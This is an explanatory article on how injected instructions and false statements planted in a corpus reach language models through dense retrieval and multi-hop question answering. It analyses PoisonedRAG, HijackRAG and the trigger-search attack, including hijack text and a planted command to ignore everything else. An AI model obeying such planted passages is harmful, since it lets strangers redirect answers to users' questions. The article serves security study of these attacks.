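# How injected instructions enter multi-hop question answering through dense retrieval

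## Background: searching by meaning, answering in several hops, and injected instructions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by fetching passages from a text collection, the corpus, and giving them to a language model together with the question. This lets the model use documents that were not in its training data, but it also lets anyone who can add a document to the corpus put text in the model's input. If the document contains an instruction and the model follows it, the document's writer has influenced the answer to someone else's question. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker types nothing into the system and relies on a search to retrieve the text.

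Some questions take several searches because later queries depend on the text retrieved by earlier ones. Each additional search could retrieve a planted passage, but it could also retrieve genuine text and lead the model to drop the planted instructions. Which effect is larger depends first on how the search ranks text.

### Dense retrieval

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a system with a retriever that picks passages and a generator that writes the answer. Their corpus was the December 2018 Wikipedia, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, received the question and a retrieved passage joined end to end. Later systems usually paste several passages into one prompt, but there too only wording and layout separate the user's question from text that a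 stranger may have written. Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in being able to revise or expand the stored knowledge directly, without retraining the model, but an attacker relies on the same property.

The retriever followed a design that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues had set out shortly before in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). The design uses two neural networks. The passage encoder $E_P$ turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, and the question encoder $E_Q$ turns the question into a vector of the same length. The similarity of question $q$ and passage $p$ is the dot product of their vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results.

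$$\text{sim}_{\text{dot}}(q,p) = E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\,p_i$$

Here $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the $i$-th numbers of the two embeddings, and $d$ is how many numbers each embedding has. Other systems use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is the dot product divided by the product of their magnitudes.

$$\text{sim}_{\text{cos}}(q,p) = \frac{E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p)}{\lVert E_Q(q)\rVert\,\lVert E_P(p)\rVert}$$

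For vectors of length one, the two formulas give the same number. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) lists both as standard choices, along with straight-line distance. Karpukhin and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried performed about equally well.

A passage's embedding does not depend on the question, so the system can compute all the passage embeddings once and store them. When a question arrives, the system computes one new embedding, compares it with the stored ones and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. The language model sees only these passages from the corpus. Karpukhin and colleagues intended $k$ to be between 20 and 100, but several of the attack experiments use five.

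Dense retrieval improves on keyword search by matching meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which can be answered by a passage that calls Sauron the "villain". On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their retriever ranked a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for the keyword method BM25. Keyword search did better on one of their five datasets, SQuAD, whose annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passages and so reused words from them.

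The encoders learn from examples. Each holds a question, one passage $p^+$ that answers it and several passages $p^-_j$ that do not, and training reduces this quantity:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The training loss falls as the answering passage scores higher relative to the others, so the retriever learns what an answer to a given question tends to look like. The formula has no term for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. Karpukhin and colleagues put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of each passage, but in an open corpus whoever writes the passage can write the title too.

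In an invented example, someone asks when the Alder Bridge opened, and the question encoder returns the two-dimensional vector (0.8, 0.6). The corpus holds three passages. Their vectors, like the question's, have length one, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous page, one sentence: the Alder Bridge opened in 1978 (false) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
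| City archive, a long history of the bridge that mentions its opening in 1931 (true) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.224 + 0.576 = 0.80 |
| Gardening page on alder trees | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.00 |

The false sentence ranks first because it is about exactly what the user asked, while the archive's page is about many things. With $k=1$ the model reads only the false date, but with $k=2$ it reads both dates and has to choose between them. The larger $k$ also makes it easier for the anonymous page to be retrieved, because the page must score higher than the $k$-th best genuine passage. That passage's score, called the competition level, is 0.80 when $k=1$ and 0.00 when $k=2$. The similarity formula can also affect the ranking. If the archive's vector were twice as long, (0.56, 1.92), the archive's page would rank first by dot product, with a score of 1.60, but still second by cosine, with a score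 of 0.80.

### Questions that need more than one passage

A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs facts from two or more passages. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) points out that "hop" refers to the number of texts, not the number of inferences, so a long calculation from a single page is still one hop. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" One passage identifies the first president as Sam Nujoma, and another names his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. Nujoma is the bridge entity, the name that links the two passages, and it does not occur in the question.

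Three datasets of such questions recur in the attack experiments. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions that paid workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Some questions connect the paragraphs through a bridge entity, and others ask for a comparison of two things. MuSiQue (Trivedi and colleagues) has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, composed from existing single-hop questions. 2WikiMultihopQA (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020, *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*) has 192,606 questions generated from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata using templates and logical rules.

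These collections differ in how strictly they require multi-hop reasoning. Yang and colleagues classed 18,089 of HotpotQA's training questions as mostly single-hop, and Trivedi and colleagues describe the dataset as largely solvable without multi-hop reasoning. One HotpotQA question asks about the satirical novel that the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a system can answer without identifying who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

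Trivedi and colleagues describe the problem using two probabilities: $p$, that a model answers each step correctly, and $r$, that it guesses the last step without the earlier answers. Working through all $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, where $k$ counts hops, not retrieved passages. With the invented values $p=0.8$ and $r=0.5$, a model answers a four-hop question correctly at most 41% of the time by working through every step, and 50% of the time by guessing the last one. When building MuSiQue, they therefore removed the linking name from the later question in each pair and kept the pair only if a trained model then failed to answer that question. MuSiQue questions have up to four hops, but according to *ConRAG* (2026), 1,252 of the 2,417 answerable questions in the MuSiQue validation set have two and only 405 have four.

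The simplest way to handle a multi-hop question is to search once with the whole question. For the Namibian question, this may well find the passage on Nujoma. The passage on Pohamba is harder to find if it says that he followed Nujoma but never uses the words "first President", because its vector is then less similar to the question's.

A second design searches again with a query that includes what the first search found. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, feed the question and the passages retrieved so far into the query encoder $g$, which returns a fresh vector for step $t$:

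$$\mathbf{q}_t = g(q, p_1, \ldots, p_{t-1})$$

The next passage is the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with $\mathbf{q}_t$. In the Namibia example, the second query vector represents the question plus the passage on Nujoma, and can lie close to a passage about Nujoma's successor. In practice, the system follows several candidate sequences at once and ranks them by the sum of their dot products. Xiong and colleagues fixed the number of searches at two and used one shared encoder for queries and passages, which they found worked better than two separate encoders.

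On HotpotQA, their recall in the top two passages was 65.9%, compared with 25.2% for a single search using Karpukhin and colleagues' design. When they trained the retriever without regard to the order of the passages, recall fell to 17.6%, below the single search, so the gain depends on learning which text leads to which. Because the text of a retrieved passage becomes part of the next query, a planted passage retrieved at the first step also changes the vector the system uses to search at the second.

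In the third design, the language model writes its own queries. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B to alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. In a thought, the model writes down the information it has and what is missing. An action is a command such as a search, and an observation is the result. On the Namibian question, such an agent might search for the first president, read the name, search for the successor of Sam Nujoma and stop. Each of these queries is called a sub-query, and a system that works this way is called an agentic RAG system.

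The original ReAct searched Wikipedia by page name, not by dense retrieval, and its search action returned the first five sentences of the page. Yao and colleagues deliberately made this tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look up. On HotpotQA in 2022, ReAct got 27.4% of answers exactly right, while the same model reasoning step by step without search got 29.4%. A combination of the two methods reached 35.1%. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's wrong runs and attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. What an agent reads affects what it does next, even when nobody is attacking it. Later work keeps ReAct's loop but changes the search tool. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran ReAct with a dense retriever on questions from all three datasets.

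Xiong and colleagues compared searching with sub-questions to their own method, which searches with a query that includes whole passages. They used 100 bridge questions, including one that asks for the address of the public house whose landlord is Mick Carter. Humans wrote the sub-questions and filled in the correct name of the pub, so the test only approximates a system that writes its own sub-queries. A single-hop dense retriever given these sub-questions reached 50.0% recall in the top two, against 54.9% for their own method, and the two were about level in the top ten. Sub-queries thus brought no clear gain in finding genuine passages. They do change the attacker's problem, because a planted passage that closely resembles the user's full question may lie further from a short query about Sam Nujoma.

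### Commands and false statements

An attacker who can plant a passage can use it for knowledge poisoning or for an injected instruction. Suppose the attacker again targets the Namibian question. A knowledge poisoning passage could state, in the tone of an encyclopaedia, that some other politician succeeded Nujoma. A passage with an injected instruction could tell the language model to disregard the question and print a certain phrase. *HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes planted text that misleads by its meaning from planted text that contains a prompt.

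Knowledge poisoning works when the model trusts the passages over its own memory, as its designers intend. An injected instruction works only if the model treats part of a passage as a command, which its designers do not want and may have trained it not to do. A genuine passage that names Pohamba contradicts a poisoned passage that names a false successor, so a careful model can weigh the two, but it does not contradict an injected command, because the command makes no claim about Namibia.

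The difference between false statements and injected instructions grows when a question takes several hops. If a false statement names the wrong first president, every later search goes wrong, even though the model has not followed an injected instruction. An injected instruction that arrives at the first hop must either take effect immediately or continue to influence the model during later searches. The experiments do not always separate the two methods, and a single planted passage can use both, so a success rate means little unless we know which kind of text produced it.

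### Measuring an attack that has several steps

The plainest measure of the search stage is the retrieval rate, the share of queries for which a planted passage reaches the top-k. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score instead. It combines precision $P$, the fraction of the top-k that the attacker planted, with recall $R$, the fraction of the planted passages that reached the top-k:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

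If an attacker plants five passages for a question and they fill all five retrieved places, $P=R=1$ and F1 is 1.0, so the model receives no genuine text. If an attacker plants one passage and it reaches the top five every time, the retrieval rate is 100%, but $P=0.2$, $R=1$ and F1 is only 0.33. With $k=10$, the highest possible F1 for five planted passages is 0.67. F1 scores are therefore comparable only between experiments with the same $k$ and the same number of planted passages.

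Exact match is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. In its strict form, the output must be the same as the reference answer. Choi and colleagues use a looser form, which counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. Ho and colleagues also report an F1 score, which measures agreement with the reference answer and is unrelated to planted passages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions for which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. Exact match and ASR need not add up to one, because an attack can make an answer wrong without producing the intended output, and under the looser definition a response that contains both the right answer and the attacker's phrase counts towards both.

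ASR puts a single number on a chain of events. For an injected instruction to succeed in a system that searches repeatedly, three conditions have to hold:

1. The retriever returns the planted passage at some hop.
2. The model obeys the instruction.
3. Later searches do not undo the effect.

The last condition is easy to overlook because a system that searches only once meets it automatically, but in an agent it can determine whether the attack succeeds. Choi and colleagues observe that an agent may recover from a single misleading document through later searches, so their attack uses a chain of documents that leads the agent from one to the next.

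Take invented figures. The retriever returns the planted passage for 95% of questions. When the model has the passage in front of it, it obeys in 40% of cases, and when it has obeyed, the effect lasts to the final answer in 50%. Then

$$\text{ASR} = 0.95 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.19$$

The attack fails four times out of five even though the attacker has almost completely beaten the search component. Each factor is conditional on the one before, so multiplying them does not assume that the events are independent. The multiplication is still a simplification, because a planted passage may appear at several hops and so have several chances to work.

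Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in October 2024 with Llama 3 8B, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. On HotpotQA questions, two of the attacks they compared with their full method had an F1 of 1.0, meaning that planted passages filled all five places. One was a cut-down version of the full method, without the text meant to pull the model away from the question, and its ASR was only 0.22. The other was an older prompt-injection attack that they had adapted to RAG, and its ASR was 0.31. The system searched once and retrieved no genuine passages, so neither later searches nor competing passages can explain why the model mostly did not carry out the instruction.

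That experiment also shows that a test can use a multi-hop dataset without testing multi-hop retrieval. Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions from HotpotQA, searched once with the full text of each and passed the top five passages to the model. Many other studies do the same. Choi and colleagues note that earlier black-box attacks, which need no access to a model's internal parameters, were aimed mainly at systems with a single retrieval step. When a test searches only once, using the user's question as the query, the attacker knows the exact query in advance and the model receives no further passages. The results therefore bear on the first two conditions but not the third. Even a test that allows repeated searches may involve only one, because many HotpotQA questions can be answered from a single passage and an agent may stop after its first search.

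## Copying the question into the planted passage: PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG

An attacker who knows which query the system will run can copy that query into the planted passage. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack on this idea. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer and can add a few texts to the corpus, but cannot read the corpus or send queries to the language model. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot access the retriever either.

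The planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it in the top-k for the question, and the language model must give the wrong answer after reading it. These can conflict. A passage that consists only of the question would rank very highly, but it claims nothing, so the model would not take a wrong answer from it. Zou and colleagues therefore split the planted text $P$ into two parts, joined end to end:

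$$P = S \oplus I$$

Here $S$ is the trigger text, meant for the retriever, and $I$ is the false statement, meant for the language model. To create $I$, the attacker first has GPT-4 write about 30 words that present the wrong answer as fact, then checks whether a language model that sees only these words gives that answer. If it does not, GPT-4 writes another version. For HotpotQA questions, this took 1.24 attempts on average. The attacker then uses the question, word for word, as $S$.

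In the white-box version, the attacker can read the retriever's parameters and changes the copied question to raise the similarity further:

$$S = \arg\max_{S'}\ \text{sim}\big(E_Q(q),\, E_P(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

The search method, HotFlip, replaces one piece of the text at a time. It chooses each replacement using the retriever's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the score. The formula scores $S'$ and $I$ together because the retriever embeds the passage as a whole.

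### Why a copied question ranks highly

Zou and colleagues reason that nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. This is exactly true if one encoder handles both questions and passages and the system uses cosine similarity, because the cosine of a vector with itself is 1, the highest possible value. It isn't guaranteed with two separate encoders or a dot product. Under a dot product, for example, a genuine passage with a long vector could score higher. In practice, the choice of formula hardly mattered. With the copied question, retrieval F1 was 1.0 on HotpotQA and 0.96 on Natural Questions under both formulas.

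The rest of the passage can still pull its vector away from the question. In the Alder Bridge example, the question's vector was (0.8, 0.6) and the best genuine passage scored 0.80. As a rough approximation, we can treat a passage's vector as the average of its parts' vectors, rescaled to length one, although real encoders process the parts together. The false statement about the opening date still has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A command to print some phrase has nothing to do with the bridge, so we can give it the same vector as the gardening page, (−0.6, 0.8).

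| Planted passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| False statement alone | 0.96 |
| Question and false statement | 0.99 |
| Command alone | 0.00 |
| Question and command, with equal weight | 0.71 |
| Question and command, with the question counting double | 0.89 |

With $k=1$, the planted passage must score above 0.80 to be retrieved. The passage with the false statement does so even without the copied question, because it is about the right subject. The passage with the command needs the copied question, and still scores too low if the command makes up too much of the passage.

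Known biases of dense retrievers also favour this kind of passage. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes preferences for shorter documents, for the query's exact words over synonyms, for relevant text near the start, and for documents that repeat the names of the things they are about. A short passage that opens with the user's question fits at least the first three. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) measured the preference for early text by moving the sentence with the evidence to different places in a document, and found it especially strong in Contriever-MSMARCO, which the attack experiments also use. However, position does not seem to explain why copying the question works. When Zou and colleagues put the question after the false statement instead of before it, a shift of at most a few dozen words, F1 stayed at 1.0 on HotpotQA and fell only from 0.96 to 0.95 on Natural Questions.

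### Results with false statements

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five. With Google's PaLM 2, since superseded, the black-box attack had an ASR of 0.97 on Natural Questions, 0.99 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MS-MARCO. Across eight models of that generation, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the ASR ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

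An attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output, which slightly overstated the success rate. When Zou and colleagues read the outputs for Natural Questions, they found an attack success rate against GPT-4 of 0.92 instead of 0.97.

All these figures are for knowledge poisoning, but Zou and colleagues also tested an injected instruction and, separately, each half of their own attack for comparison. The results below are for PaLM 2, again with five texts planted and five retrieved.

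| Planted text | Natural Questions, F1 / ASR | HotpotQA, F1 / ASR | MS-MARCO, F1 / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.0 / 0.03 | 1.0 / 0.06 | 1.0 / 0.02 |
| False statement alone | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.36 / 0.57 |
| Question and false statement | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.0 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Instruction that contains the question | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.71 |

On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, adding the copied question to the false statement at least roughly doubles its F1. On HotpotQA it makes no difference, because the false statement alone already fills almost every place in the search results. Zou and colleagues do not explain this. One plausible reason is that a false answer to a two-hop question mentions everything in the question, while each genuine passage covers only one of the hops. The planted passage would then have little competition, and a system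 that searches once with the full question would be easier to attack on multi-hop questions than on simple ones.

An agent that writes its own sub-queries reduces this advantage. Zou and colleagues also ran the black-box attack, unchanged, on a ReAct agent that could retrieve documents repeatedly before answering. The ASR fell to 0.72 on Natural Questions, 0.58 on HotpotQA and 0.52 on MS-MARCO, so the attack still succeeded on more than half of the questions. The fall was largest on HotpotQA, at 41 percentage points. This fits the idea that a passage written for the whole question matches sub-queries less well, but the paper gives no retrieval figures for the agent. The agent may instead have read the planted texts and then found better evidence.

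Two other systems that check what they retrieve resisted the attack somewhat better than the basic design, but less well than the agent. On HotpotQA the ASR was 0.87 against Self-RAG, which trains the model to decide when to use retrieved text, and 0.76 against CRAG, which grades the retrieved passages for relevance. A relevance check has trouble with these passages because they are relevant, though false.

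### Adding a command: HijackRAG

Zhang and colleagues used the copied question to deliver an injected instruction. Their planted passage has three parts: the retrieval text $R$, the hijack text $H$ and the instruction $I$, which here stands for a command instead of a false statement. The retrieval text is again the question itself. The hijack text is supposed to turn the model away from the question and towards the instruction, which in the experiments was to print a fixed phrase unrelated to the question.

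Zhang and colleagues took the hijack texts from a public collection of more than 600,000 prompts written for a competition in manipulating language models. They removed the long, irrelevant and near-identical prompts and turned the rest into templates. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes the two-part attack in PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG, with one part aimed at the ranking and the other at the answer, as the standard approach in later research.

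The set-up resembled that of Zou and colleagues, with 100 questions per dataset, five planted texts per question and five retrieved places. The language models were small open ones of the time: Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and ChatGLM3 6B. On HotpotQA in October 2024, the complete attack had an ASR of 0.92, 0.97 and 0.94 on the three models. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the passage to see what each contributed. These are the HotpotQA figures for Llama 3 8B:

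| Planted passage | F1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: question, hijack text and instruction | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Without the hijack text | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Without the question | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Older prompt injection, adapted to RAG | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Complete, with the question optimised for the retriever | 1.0 | 0.81 |

Without the copied question, the retriever never returned the passage containing the command, on this dataset or the other two. False statements on HotpotQA, however, hardly needed the copied question to be retrieved. A command is not about the topic of the query, so its passage needs the copied question to be similar enough to the query for retrieval.

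The hijack text accounts for the rise in attack success from 0.22 to 0.97, since retrieval F1 was 1.0 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues say that the hijack text captures the model's attention, but they measured only the final output. They also do not report what the model did in the 78% of cases where it ignored the bare instruction.

A plain instruction can work without hijack text. The one that Zou and colleagues planted for comparison succeeded on 93% of HotpotQA questions with PaLM 2. The models and requests differed between the two experiments. Zou and colleagues' instruction asked for a particular answer to the user's question, which is close to what the model was already doing, whereas printing an unrelated phrase means abandoning the task.

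In the last row of the table, an attacker who could read the retriever's parameters did worse than one who only copied the question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that optimising the text for similarity makes it less natural, which weakens its effect on the language model. On HotpotQA, optimisation could not raise the F1 score, because copying the question had already achieved 1.0. Zou and colleagues saw a smaller drop on HotpotQA with PaLM 2, from 0.99 to 0.94, and offer a second possible reason, that the copied question may itself help to persuade the model. A passage that opens with the user's question looks like an answer to it, and the optimised version looks less like one. Neither team tested its explanation separately.

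### What the figure of 0.97 rests on

The experiment tested Llama 3 8B only when all five retrieved passages came from the attacker and contained the same command. It does not show whether the model would follow the command if genuine passages were also retrieved, or whether one copy would be enough. The system searched only once, so the experiment also does not show whether the effect would last through later hops.

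Zhang and colleagues' runs with ten places are more informative on the first point, because at least five of the ten passages were then genuine. The attack still succeeded in most cases, but its ASR on HotpotQA fell from 0.97 to 0.87 with Llama 3 8B, from 0.92 to 0.78 with Llama 2 13B and from 0.94 to 0.88 with ChatGLM3 6B. F1 fell from 1.0 to 0.67, which is the highest value that five planted passages can reach with ten places, so the retriever still returned all five and only the model's behaviour changed. Zhang and colleagues instead present the lower F1 as a sign that the larger number of places weakened the attack.

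HijackRAG reports that its attack success rate (ASR) stayed fairly stable when the number of retrieved passages increased to 50. False statements seem to become less effective among that many passages. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack had an ASR of only 0.41 on HotpotQA with 50 retrieved passages. This difference would make sense if genuine passages can contradict a false claim but not a command. However, the two experiments used different models, which could also explain the difference.

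Zhang and colleagues name Contriever as their default retriever, but the ASRs in their main comparison appear to come from Contriever-ms, a version with further training on MS-MARCO. They are the same as the ASRs listed elsewhere for Contriever-ms on all three datasets, for both the black-box and the white-box attack. With plain Contriever, the ASR on HotpotQA was 0.81 instead of 0.97 for the black-box attack and 0.72 instead of 0.81 for the white-box attack.

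The retriever's effect is odd because F1 on HotpotQA was 1.0 with both retrievers, so the model read only the five planted passages either way. The retriever probably mattered because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the hijack texts. For each question, their procedure scores each candidate text by how similar the complete passage containing it would be to the question, and keeps the five with the highest scores. A different retriever gives different scores and so can select different hijack texts, some of which may work better on the language model.

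This selection step also makes the label "black-box" questionable. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the retriever's architecture but not its parameters, yet their procedure calculates the scores with the retriever's own encoders. This access seems to matter, because in another of their tests, on Natural Questions, F1 was at least 0.99 against the retriever the passages were made for but between 0.70 and 0.92 against a different one. If the passages had depended only on the question, they would have been the same in every case. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever should expect results closer to the lower range, although the ASR there was still between 0.63 and 0.94.

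The selection may also have affected the comparison with the optimised attack. The white-box procedure optimises the question around a given hijack text but does not select the best-scoring hijack texts. Some of the fall from 0.97 to 0.81 could therefore come from different hijack texts rather than unnatural wording.

Copying the question also limits which questions the attack affects. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 other questions from each dataset, and none retrieved a planted passage. Zou and colleagues ran 1,000 other questions, and 0.3% retrieved one. On HotpotQA, however, reworded versions of the target questions still retrieved most of Zhang and colleagues' planted passages. But an attacker has to guess what users will ask and plant new text for each question.

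### With a single planted document

Planting five passages per question is convenient for an experiment, but some attackers could not plant that many. In Zou and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, the ASR was 1.00 when all five retrieved texts were planted and 0.54 when only one was. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) examined successful PoisonedRAG attacks and found that a single planted passage could reproduce most of them, so the passages do not necessarily work together. Additional passages may mainly crowd out genuine text and give the attacker more chances to include one that produces the intended answer.

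*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows only one planted document per question. The document contains no commands. It states that the correct answer used to be accepted, describes invented events that overturned it, and claims that several authorities now agree on the wrong one. On HotpotQA, the ASR was between 0.74 and 0.80 with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.22 to 0.46 for PoisonedRAG limited to one document. The corpus held only 200 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a planted document would be retrieved from among millions. The figures are also unstable. In a separate run with the same retriever and Llama 3 8B, the ASR on HotpotQA was 0.70 instead of 0.80, a difference about as large as ToxicRAG's lead over the best competing attack.

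Commands can also work with a single document, and on much newer models than Llama 3 8B. In *DenialRAG* (2026), a direct instruction had an ASR of 91% to 99% on GPT-5.2, depending on the dataset. On GPT-5.5, the most effective attack was a false statement presented as an update. Newer models appear vulnerable to both methods, but which one works better has to be tested on each model.

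## Searching for trigger text: the 2026 retrieval-barrier study

HijackRAG's command never reached the language model unless a copy of the question came with it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026, USENIX Security 2026) studied this obstacle on a larger scale. Most earlier tests of injected instructions had skipped the search. Some had the user ask about the latest email, which the experimenters had planted, and others used a corpus that contained only the planted text. Such tests measure whether a model obeys a command, but not how often the command would be retrieved.

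Chang and colleagues drew 100 queries from each of 11 corpora in BEIR, a standard collection of search benchmarks that covers web search, medicine, finance, fact-checking and other fields. For every query they planted one passage that told the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". The retriever never returned this passage in its top five, whether the corpus held 26,000 passages or 8.8 million.

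This result depends on the command being unrelated to the query. In a separate test with the retriever Contriever, Chang and colleagues planted a false statement about the subject of the question, again without trigger text. The statement reached the top five for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. Their description of retrieval as the bottleneck of indirect prompt injection is therefore accurate for commands unrelated to the query.

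### The score a planted passage has to beat

Like Zou and colleagues, Chang and colleagues split the planted passage into two parts, here trigger text $x$ and attack text $A$. The attack text contains the command and stays fixed. The trigger text does not have to make sense to a reader, so an attacker can search for text that is more likely to be retrieved than a copy of the question.

The passage enters the top-k if its similarity to the query $q$ is higher than the competition level $s_k(q)$:

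$$\text{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x \oplus A)\big) > s_k(q)$$

Here $E$ is an embedding model used for both queries and passages, and sim is cosine similarity. Read literally, the paper's formula compares the planted passage with the genuine passage ranked $k+1$, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that the $k$-th is meant.

The attacker in this study cannot read the corpus and so does not know $s_k(q)$. The attacker can only make the left-hand side as large as possible and hope that it is enough. Chang and colleagues prove that deciding whether any trigger can reach a given score is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof constructs a case in which the trigger's tokens stand for whole numbers that must add up to exactly a target $s$. A trigger that misses the target scores at most $1 - 1/(20s^2)$, which is 0.9995 for $s=10$. Real competition levels are far lower,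 so an attacker does not need to solve these hard cases.

### Finding a trigger by sampling and scoring

The attacker has no access to the embedding model's parameters but can send it text and receive embeddings, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. Chang and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to search for trigger text, a general technique first developed for simulating rare events.

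The attacker searches for a fixed-length sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At first, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every position. The attacker draws a batch of random sequences, puts each one in front of the attack text, and gets an embedding of the resulting passage. A sequence's score is the similarity between its passage's embedding and the query's embedding. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring sequences, makes their tokens more likely at the positions where they occurred, and draws another batch.

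Almost every sequence in the first batch is nonsense, but a few score slightly higher than the rest, perhaps because they contain a word close to the query's subject. Such words become more common in later batches, and more sequences combine several of them. Chang and colleagues print only one example of a finished trigger for a question. Most of its words also occur in the question, but without the grammar that connected them there.

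The search is cheap because it examines a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. Chang and colleagues needed at most 150,000 embeddings per query, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and up to $0.76 with a model from Alibaba. However, each target query requires a separate search.

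The Alder Bridge example shows why a trigger can work better than a copy of the question. As before, the question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the command has (−0.6, 0.8), and a passage's vector is the rescaled average of its parts. Suppose the search finds a trigger with the vector (0.96, −0.28) and the same weight as the command.

| Trigger text | Similarity of the trigger alone | Similarity of trigger and command together |
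|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00 |
| Copy of the question | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Trigger found by search | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The trigger and the command add up to (0.36, 0.52), which points in nearly the same direction as the question. The trigger alone is less similar to the question than a copy of the question is, but it cancels most of the command's component in the wrong direction. With $k=1$, the competition level was 0.80, so the retriever returns the passage with the searched trigger first and leaves out the passage with the copied question.

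Real triggers seem to rely less on cancelling one particular command. Chang and colleagues placed a trigger found for one attack text in front of other, randomly chosen texts. It raised their similarity to the query every time, in some cases from about −0.1 to 0.76. An attacker can therefore change the command without running a new search.

### Averaging, and what the theorem assumes

Many embedding models calculate a vector for each token and then combine these vectors into one, often by averaging. In a plain average, a token contributes the same amount regardless of its position or neighbors. The attacker can therefore improve each position in the trigger almost independently, and the search does this by adjusting the probabilities for each position separately.

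Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because a ten-token trigger is short compared with a command of about 60 words. Suppose all token vectors have the same length, the ten trigger tokens point exactly towards the query, and 60 command tokens all point in one direction at right angles to it. The similarity would be only $10/\sqrt{10^2+60^2} \approx 0.16$. Real triggers produce much higher similarities, so either the command's vectors partly cancel each other or the model gives more weight to words that indicate a subject.

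Chang and colleagues also offer a theorem about the search. It assumes that the score of a trigger is a sum of separate contributions from its $n$ tokens:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees a trigger whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the vocabulary size, and the number of samples per batch grows only logarithmically with $1/\delta$.

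The assumption does not hold exactly, even for a model that takes a plain average, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the passage's vector, which depends on all the tokens together. If the scores did add up, the attacker could build the best trigger by choosing the best token for each position, without repeated sampling. The hardness proof in the same paper relies on this division, since it uses embeddings that add up but scores that do not. Real encoders depart further from the assumption because their layers let each token affect the vectors of the others before pooling.

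The published proof also has a gap. One step holds only if the average score in a batch is above the cut-off for keeping a sequence. The attacker keeps only the small share of sequences with the highest scores, so the average will usually be below the cut-off. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

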